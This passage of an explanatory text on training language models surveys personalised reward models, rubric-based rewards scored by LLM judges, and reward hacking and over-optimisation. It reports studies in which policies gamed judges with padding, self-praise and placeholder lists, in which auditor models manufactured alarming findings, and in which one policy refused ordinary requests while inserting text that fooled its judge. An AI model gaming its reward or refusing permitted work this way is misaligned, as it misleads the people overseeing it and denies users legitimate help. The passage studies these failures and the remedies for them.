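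The experiment with Anthropic's data gives a rough idea of how much separating labels can help. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels predicted helpfulness choices 72.6 per cent of the time, against 68.2 per cent for the model trained on the mixture. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7 per cent of the trick prompts, against 25.1 per cent for the model trained on the mixture. But the harmlessness model predicted helpfulness choices no better than chance, so using the wrong group's model can be worse than using a shared one. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite a study by Barnett and colleagues in which modelling variation within and between labellers produced better rewards than treating them all alike.

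Anthropic's data has two large groups with many labels each, whereas a single user may provide only a handful. If statistical error falls with the square root of the number of labels, dividing a fixed set equally among 1,000 users and training a separate model for each makes the error about 32 times as large. Random mistakes further increase the number of labels needed, by a factor of 2.8 at a 20 per cent error rate. A practical system would have to share most of what it learns between users and estimate only a few differences for each. It would also have to store information about people's tastes, and it would have almost no information about a new user.

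Personalisation helps only if each person whose preferences count can receive a separate output. The psychiatrists weren't the chatbot's users, so learning each psychiatrist's standard would not settle which standard to apply to a person in crisis. A company launching a product shows the same demo to the whole audience, so it has to choose between a version that most people mildly prefer and one that a few would love.

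## Written criteria scored by a language model

A company that has to settle on one standard for its demos can write that standard down as a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model check outputs against it as often as training requires. People still decide what matters, but they can do so once for each prompt or type of task instead of judging every output.

### From a checklist to a reward

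Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the usual formula. Each prompt has its own criteria, and each criterion has a weight w. An LLM judge reads the prompt and the output and gives a verdict c on each criterion, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the output meets:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Suppose a company grades a product demo on three virtues and one fault:

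| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the product finishing a real task | 5 | Yes |
| Explains who the product is for | 3 | No |
| Lasts under three minutes | 2 | Yes |
| Promises a feature that doesn't exist | −2 | No |

Gunjal and colleagues reword each fault as something to avoid, so the last criterion becomes "avoids promising a feature that doesn't exist", with a weight of +2. This demo avoids the fault and earns those points, so its reward is (5 + 2 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2 + 2) = 9/12, or 0.75. If it had made the false promise, it would have scored 7/12, or 0.58. Using a weight of −2 instead would reduce the denominator to 8, and a perfect demo would score 10/8, above the intended maximum of 1.

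The division keeps rewards comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty. GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt anyway, so it would produce the same advantages without the division.

An exact check is a rubric with a single criterion. Adding criteria allows partial credit. The demo rubric has ten possible scores instead of the two in a pass-or-fail check, so the answers in a GRPO group are less likely to all get the same score, which would leave the policy with nothing to learn from. Rubrics can help even when an exact check exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that uses them to penalise bad reasoning behind a correct mathematical answer.

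Like any additive formula, a weighted sum can't express that a demo should either announce its result early or build suspense, but not both. A rubric's writer can get around this by making the whole combination one criterion, if they know that the two features interact. A weighted sum also lets a demo make up for a serious failure by meeting minor criteria. A demo that never shows the product working but meets every other criterion scores 0.58, the same as the demo above with a false promise added.

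Alternatively, the developer can show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and the weighted sum explicit aggregation. Implicit aggregation lets the judge treat a failure on one criterion as disqualifying, but the developer can no longer see exactly how the judge reached the mark.

### How much rubrics helped in medicine and science

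Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested both versions on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o read a reference answer to each question and wrote the criteria, an average of 7.5 per question. One question asked how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric gave the most weight to using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and less to explaining why doctors correct the problem only partly at first.

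The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Checking every criterion separately takes about 120 verdicts per question, which is routine for a language model but would be impractical for people.

They measured the results on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria that doctors wrote, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

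| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Judge's mark out of ten | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Same general rubric for every question | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Rubric for each question, weighted sum | 0.26–0.30 | 0.30–0.33 |
| Rubric for each question, one overall mark | 0.31–0.32 | 0.37–0.39 |
| Judge's mark out of ten, with reference answer | 0.32 | 0.38 |

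The ranges cover rubrics from the two models. The best rubric reward raised the HealthBench score by 28 per cent relative to a plain mark out of ten. That reward used the overall mark, and the weighted sum did clearly worse on both tests. On HealthBench, a general rubric was no better than no rubric, so criteria need to fit the question.

Given the last row, the case for rubrics is weaker than the 28 per cent gain suggests. A judge that compared each answer with the reference answer did about as well as one with a rubric, and the rubrics were written from those same reference answers. Much of the gain probably came from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through a rubric or a reference answer. Another of the team's experiments supports this. The trained policy scored 35.9 per cent on HealthBench when o3-mini saw the reference answers before writing the rubrics, and 32.4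 per cent when it did not.

The exact weights seemed to matter little. In a separate comparison using overall marks, policies scored 0.37 with the full rubrics, 0.38 without weights and 0.38 without the criteria about faults. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 0.36. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the criteria about faults added nothing because a model cannot easily predict which mistakes another model will make.

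Rubrics produced a better policy than plain marks with judges of every size tested, and the gain was largest for a cheap judge with only 7 billion parameters. A small model may be unable to tell whether medical advice is good overall but still be able to check whether it mentions a particular dose.

### Where the criteria come from

Experts are the obvious people to write the criteria, but their time is expensive. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench. *Rubric-Based Benchmarking and Reinforcement Learning for Advancing LLM Instruction Following* (2025), from Meta, introduced more than 1,600 prompts with expert-curated rubrics. Training sets often have many more prompts than that, so developers usually have a model write the criteria and look for cheaper ways to include human judgement.

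Criteria can be derived from a reference answer or by contrasting good and bad outputs. *OpenRubrics* (2025) uses preference pairs, deriving criteria from the differences between the preferred and the rejected answer. It keeps a rubric only if judging with it reproduces the recorded preference. This turns unexplained choices into criteria that people can read and correct, but if the preference labels favour long answers, the criteria could too.

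A model can also write rubrics by imitating ones that people have written. *RubricRAG* (2026) retrieves human rubrics for similar prompts and shows them to the model as examples. The resulting rubrics were closer to what doctors had written than those from a model given no examples or the same few examples for every prompt. Without retrieved examples, models captured the general intent of the medical rubrics but missed their finer clinical detail.

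In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters who writes a rubric. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with previously recorded human preferences, covering conversation, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most rubrics had four to six criteria. The researchers then asked several models to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric the model had written itself, and with the human rubric.

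| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Some judges scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. The gap between human and model-written rubrics would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. The gap was similar for weak and strong judges, so using a better judge didn't make up for a poor rubric.

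Extra computation didn't help much either. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent, when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of four. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 per cent with two human-written criteria and 85.3 per cent with eight.

The models tended to miss what a prompt left unsaid. One user asked for code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to say so and define what it would cover. The model wrote a rubric that required particular software libraries and assumed full coverage was possible, so an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything scored better. Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic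 of an answer that had assumed 3 per cent.

Depending on the method, generated rubrics included between 26 and 54 per cent of the human criteria, and most of their criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. These figures may overstate the problem, because a criterion can be valid even if one group of annotators left it out. *Rubricon* (2026) uses a fairer test in this respect, scoring the same answers with a generated rubric and an expert one and checking whether the two rankings agree.

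Even with human rubrics, the judges were wrong at least about 15 per cent of the time. In one case the rubric required a screenplay about a real professional quarterback. The judge marked both answers as failing this requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking some criteria as mandatory. A developer using a rubric as a reward could give zero to any output that fails a mandatory criterion, much as the Microsoft researchers set a minimum for the task before improving style. Zhang and colleagues also warn that yes-or-no criteria may not suit creative writing, where quality comes in degrees.

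### Judges that compare outputs

A judge can also compare outputs, with or without a rubric. The simplest reward is the share of comparisons that an output wins. With 16 answers to a prompt, comparing every pair takes 120 judgements, while comparing each answer with one reference takes 16, or 32 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. If a policy writes programs that draw pictures, a judge that accepts images can compare the pictures.

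If the reference is much better than anything the policy can produce, every answer loses to it, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. The same happens once every answer beats the reference. Using one of the policy's own recent answers as the reference avoids both problems, because the reference then improves along with the policy.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that comparing investigations was more robust than scoring them individually in a task that is hard to grade. They trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. When the reward scored one investigation at a time, the policy learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. They also included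 models with nothing to hide, which kept false alarms rare. The best policy scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

This result comes from one task, and the earlier rewards differed from the final one in other ways. In the experiment with rewritten answers described earlier, Tripathi and colleagues found that judges were easier to fool when they compared answers than when they scored each one separately. A comparison holds the prompt fixed, but it doesn't remove a judge's preference for the wrong kind of answer.

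Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists several biases of language-model judges. A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, longer answers, or answers it wrote itself. It also tends to grade badly on problems it can't solve. Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders cancels the order bias, and a word limit reduces the length bias. A judge may also favour fluent, confident prose, which is harder to control for because good answers often have it too.

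### When judges prefer model prose to experts

Researchers at Meta ran into this problem when they tried to train a model to write better (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Autoresearch*). They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer-science papers. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write the missing section at about the original length, and used the same two models as judges. They limited the length because models without a limit wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their scores.

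The judges preferred the model's section to the expert's in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote the section and which judged it. They compared each pair in both orders, so order can't explain the result. A judge's bias towards its own writing can't fully explain it either, since the preference held across the pairings of writer and judge. When GPT-5.6 generated rubrics for the sections, the model's version scored higher every time.

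Some of these verdicts could be right, since an expert's section isn't automatically better than a model's. But the rubrics were flawed because they listed the claims, methods and results of the whole paper, so an introduction or conclusion scored higher for covering all of them. The human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose. A policy trained on such rubrics would learn to summarize the whole paper in every section.

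Li and colleagues kept the idea of a rubric and changed how a model writes one. Their method works as follows:

1. Take expert texts, split each into a context and the part that follows, and have a model write its own version of that part.
2. Give a language model a set of instructions, called a meta-prompt, for writing a rubric from the context alone.
3. Score both versions with the resulting rubrics and calculate the gap, the expert's score minus the model's.
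4. Show an optimiser model the meta-prompt, the gap and the cases where the expert lost, and ask it for a revision that would widen the gap.
5. Repeat, and keep the best meta-prompt.
6. Train the writer with reinforcement learning on the new rubrics, then start again with the improved writer.

The meta-prompt has a length limit, so the optimiser has to refine criteria instead of continually adding new ones. It also has instructions to look for real differences in quality and ignore superficial signs that a machine wrote the text.

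In the first test, the researchers used eight papers to revise the meta-prompt and five others to check it. Over seven revisions, the gap on the five held-out papers (expert score minus model score) rose from −4.2 to +2.76, first becoming positive at the fourth revision. The reported final averages, 5.0 for the experts and 2.7 for the model, imply a slightly smaller gap of 2.3. The new rubrics rewarded sections that served their specific purpose, focused on what mattered and were concise.

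A rubric could widen the gap by detecting machine-written text instead of bad writing. To test for this, Li and colleagues sorted human papers by quality. Against GPT-5.6, the gap was +1.39 for the best-written papers, +0.95 for the middle group and +0.37 for the worst. A rubric that only detected machine-written text would have favoured all three groups about equally, so the rubrics seem to measure some aspects of quality. Rubrics developed with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as judge also favoured the experts by a similar or larger margin when GPT-5.6 applied them.

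### Training a writer on the revised rubrics

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, on 2,244 sections from 561 papers. A much larger Qwen model judged its writing during training, and GPT-5.6 judged the final test, so the trained model couldn't succeed just by exploiting one judge's biases. The researchers produced three rounds of rubrics, trained on the first two and kept the third for testing. In the results below, the experts' writing is given a score of 10.

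| Writer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| After the first training run | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| After the second training run | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

Li and colleagues rank writers by their lowest score, which puts the trained model first, but the scores on each set of rubrics are more informative than the ranking. The first training run raised the model's score on the first rubrics but created new faults, and the model scored only 7.0 on the second rubrics, which targeted those faults. Models without the same faults scored above the experts on the second rubrics, so a score over 10 doesn't show that a model writes better than an expert. On the third rubrics, which weren't used in training, the model improved from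 8.4 to 9.6 and tied with Claude Opus 5.5, which is still a strong result for a model of its size.

For fiction, the model had to continue a story from where it broke off. The texts came from public-domain books, and the rubrics drew on authors with credentials such as a Pulitzer or Nobel prize. To limit the effect of memorisation, the researchers favoured less widely read works and dropped passages that a model could recite. One round of training raised the score from 2.8 to 8.2, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8. But this test used the same learned rubrics as the training and changed only the judge, so the comparison favours the trained model.

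The method improved Wikipedia sections much less. The model had to write a section from only the article's title and the section heading, and Li and colleagues compared the result with articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated highly. The score rose from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without this training. The researchers suggest that the model or the judge used in training was too weak. Their tests do show that the choice of judge affects scores. When Qwen3.5-27B itself applied the revised rubrics, it scored model text above the experts' on both stories and Wikipedia sections. But the larger judge had been good enough for stories. Another likely reason is that an encyclopedia section depends on facts, and rewarding a model for including the right facts can't teach it facts it never produces.

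People also compared the trained model with the untrained one, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's paper sections 16 times to 2 and its stories 19 times to 1. They found that the untrained model didn't match the author's style and relied on similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth".

Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work in September 2026, claiming that "we've solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the claim rested on 38 human judgements, 18 of them by researchers rating sections of their own papers. The margins are too wide to be luck, but the judges had developed the method and knew what it was meant to improve. They also compared the trained model only with the same model before training. All the evidence that it matches or beats stronger models comes from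 rubrics.

The rubrics also missed a change that a simple count could detect. In the story test, the original authors' sentences averaged 17 words and the untrained model's averaged 13. After training, the model's averaged 27, and it used about half as many paragraphs as the authors. Li and colleagues added a second reward, computed by a short program, for matching the human text on such measures. Average sentence length fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

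## What happens when training pushes hard on an imperfect score

The longer sentences that Li and colleagues' rubrics missed were a mild case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways that don't serve the goal it stands for. Over-optimisation means continuing to train after quality has stopped rising with the score. Reward hacking may begin well before over-optimisation, because a policy can pick up a few such tricks while its work is still getting better overall.

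Detecting either one requires two scores. The proxy is the score that training raises. The gold score comes from a stronger or more trusted judge, and researchers use it only to check the results.

### Why a high score contains more error

Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus an error. Outputs with very high scores tend to be good, but they also tend to be ones that the scorer overrated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, then outputs with a score of s have an average quality of

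s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If both variances are 1, half of any high score is error. A company that generates 100 demos and keeps the one with the highest score will get a demo with an average score of about 3.5 but an average quality of only 1.8. A scorer that made no errors would have found one with a quality of about 2.5.

In this simple case, choosing from more demos still helps, because average quality rises with the score. Quality can fall if rare outputs get scores that are far too high. Suppose one demo in a thousand shows a faked result, which makes it worthless but gives it the top score. The company's chance of picking a fake is 1 per cent if it chooses from 10 demos, 63 per cent from 1,000, and over 99 per cent from 5,000. Reinforcement learning also makes high-scoring outputs more common, so a rare trick can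 become the policy's usual behaviour.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms.

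That changes if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. If the robot instead tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else, it averages 0.5 on both. The coin toss therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though it is worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is almost unavoidable when policies can vary continuously. If the available policies include an open set (roughly, a region with room to move in every direction), an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score.

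The argument is simplest when an agent can choose a policy at random and then stick to it. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have the same best and worst policies. A third policy is 70 per cent of the way from worst to best by the true reward, but only 40 per cent by the proxy. A fourth follows the best policy with a probability of 55 per cent and the worst otherwise. It scores higher than the third by the proxy but lower by the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. To avoid this, the two percentages would have to match for every policy, which would make the rankings identical.

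Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't help, because they also include an open set. With a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward does exist under mild conditions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result.

These theorems assume a finite number of states and actions and a Markov reward. The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts policies that training would never find, such as one that solves climate change instead of washing the dishes, so a hackable proxy won't necessarily mislead training.

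*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This definition excludes harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward, but it also excludes a policy that improves a lot and then loses half its gains.

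### What happens to features the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a proxy that measures only some of the things people care about. In their example, a recommender system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four, but the proxy counts only the first two, which are easier to measure. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100.

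Here is how optimisation could proceed from a starting point with high diversity and well-being:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, because the system had been neglecting revenue and engagement quality. After the even split, the true value falls because the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain in the proxy. The proxy keeps rising, so someone watching only the proxy would see steady progress.

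In this table the omitted features stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if these features can fall far enough, the true value can end up below any given level. The theorem requires that people always want more of every feature, that the features compete for limited resources, and that optimisation continues to its limit. It also requires that pushing any feature far enough eventually makes the situation either impossible or undesirable, which is plausible where each extra unit of a feature matters less than the one before.

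Real training stops well short of the limit, and features don't always compete. A demo can become clearer and more honest at the same time. But if a demo's length is fixed, spending more time on what the score rewards leaves less time for the rest.

### The curve that Gao and colleagues measured

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

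They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and gold quality followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where quality starts at zero. The constant α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the losses from over-optimisation grow. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and is back to zero at d = 10.

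Those constants are illustrative, since reaching d = 5 would mean choosing the best of about 200 billion answers. The experiments went up to 60,000 answers, or a d of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, so the larger experiment tested its predictions beyond that range.

For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training than smaller ones, and their quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

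The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO that train directly on preferences. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

More recent work estimates how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

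√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the original policy brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Extra data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit on the gain by only 41 per cent.

The theory treats the qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve, which is a big simplification. But the formula also explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results of experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter gold judge labelled up to 300,000 comparisons.

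### Rubrics that models learn to satisfy

Policies can exploit a single score from a reward model. Two 2026 studies from Scale AI found that they also exploit rubrics, which list what a good answer needs.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using the weighted share of rubric criteria met as the reward. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 that was not used in training.

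Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited the policy with meeting. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medical | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| Wrong new credits, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
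| Wrong new credits, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the apparent improvement came from the judge's mistakes. The judge's accuracy before training predicted this poorly, because training pushes the policy toward answers that the judge gets wrong. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

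The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether the rubrics themselves were at fault. They asked the panel to compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against answers from the untrained model. The panel's judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they were not.

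On a seven-point scale, judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Judges' usual bias is toward longer answers, so it can't explain why they preferred the shorter ones here.

The likely cause is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 per cent depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be wrong or padded. The policy's answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is a correlation, and the researchers ran each training set-up only once. The panel consisted entirely of language models, so people might have disagreed with its preferences.

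In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model on HealthBench-Hard. The gold judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72 per cent.

On science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the maximum length. The two scores moved in opposite directions, which a judge that was always too generous couldn't cause alone, because it would have given higher scores throughout.

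In these studies the judge had several biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused the decline. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore added one known bias at a time, giving a bonus of 0.5 to outputs with a particular feature. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight set-ups, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature.

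A bonus for self-praise did the most damage on HealthBench. The model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The last result is reward hacking even by the less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies*, because the model ended up worse than it started.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons before giving a score should be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, some with written reasoning and some without, then used these models as judges to train three policies.

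Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. These judges ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With the larger ones, the gold score generally peaked higher and declined later, but it still declined. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers read the outputs of one of the most successful policies and found that it refused ordinary requests and added text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as correct. Warnings in the gold judge's instructions didn't fix this. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in a public test called Arena-Hard. With only 8 billion parameters, the policy scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3.

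The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. Judges that learned to reason without these examples led to ordinary reward hacking, with low gold scores. One possible explanation is that imitating the gold judge's reasoning also copied its weaknesses, so the same tricks worked on both. If so, a gold judge is a less useful check when the training judge has learned from it.

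Agreement with the gold judge did not predict which judges would be safe to train against. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge that used rubrics from the gold judge scored 89.7 on a measure of this agreement, and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. But the gold score fell in training against the first judge and rose in training against the second.

### How much the remedies help

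A KL penalty is the standard precaution. Gao and colleagues found that it didn't improve the gold score for a given KL divergence. Its effect on quality was like stopping training early, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty did not prevent reward hacking. One possible reason comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that a suitable proxy is safe if the features it omits can't change. A KL penalty instead applies to every change in behaviour, whether or not it affects those features.

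Stopping early works if the developer knows when to stop. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, stopping at the peak would have kept a gold score of 31.2, compared with an average of 28.2 over steps 400 to 600. Developers can't detect the peak from the training judge's score, so they need the gold judge. It costs about 20 times as much per token, but it only has to grade an occasional sample.

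Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's rubric score peaked. But the signal can't detect a fault in the rubric itself. In the strong-judge medical run, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

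Stronger judges reduce the harm considerably. In the medical runs, overall quality, as rated without the rubric, fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Both policies trained with the strong judge still ended up worse than the untrained model, because a more accurate judge does not fix an incomplete rubric.

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. If quality and each model's error have a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, averaging four models raises the share of a high score that reflects quality from 50 to 80 per cent. Averaging can't remove errors that all the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. The panel's reversal also suggests that models can share errors, since three strong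 models from different companies favoured the worse answers when they used the same rubric.

Yang and colleagues' own remedy, rubric dropout, ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step. All the answers in a GRPO group face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is absent. Dropping about half the criteria had these effects on the 8-billion-parameter model:

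| Gold score | All criteria | Half dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, peak | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Medical, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, peak | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Science, steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout adds no judge calls, and it slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer who stops training at the peak gains little from dropout. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers was worse still, perhaps because it put more pressure on the criteria the policy was already exploiting.

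Dropout also can't add a criterion that nobody wrote, so some researchers change the rubric as the policy changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theoretical work supports this, showing that each round of optimisation can guarantee an improvement if a person regularly updates the proxy to cover the features that currently matter most. The system must change slowly between updates and sacrifice omitted features only to improve measured ones. The person must also know which features matter most at each point.

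In Li and colleagues' experiment with scientific writing, for example, the policy learned faults during the first training run, and training on a second set of rubrics later fixed them.

A developer can also look for faults in a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write bad answers that met every criterion, while another revised the rubric to catch them. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to one that also places Paris in Asia. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best rival method. Policies trained with these rubrics did best in 13 of 15 tests. The method catches only faults that one model can find and another can recognise, and a policy may find others over thousands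 of training steps.

### Checking the gold judge

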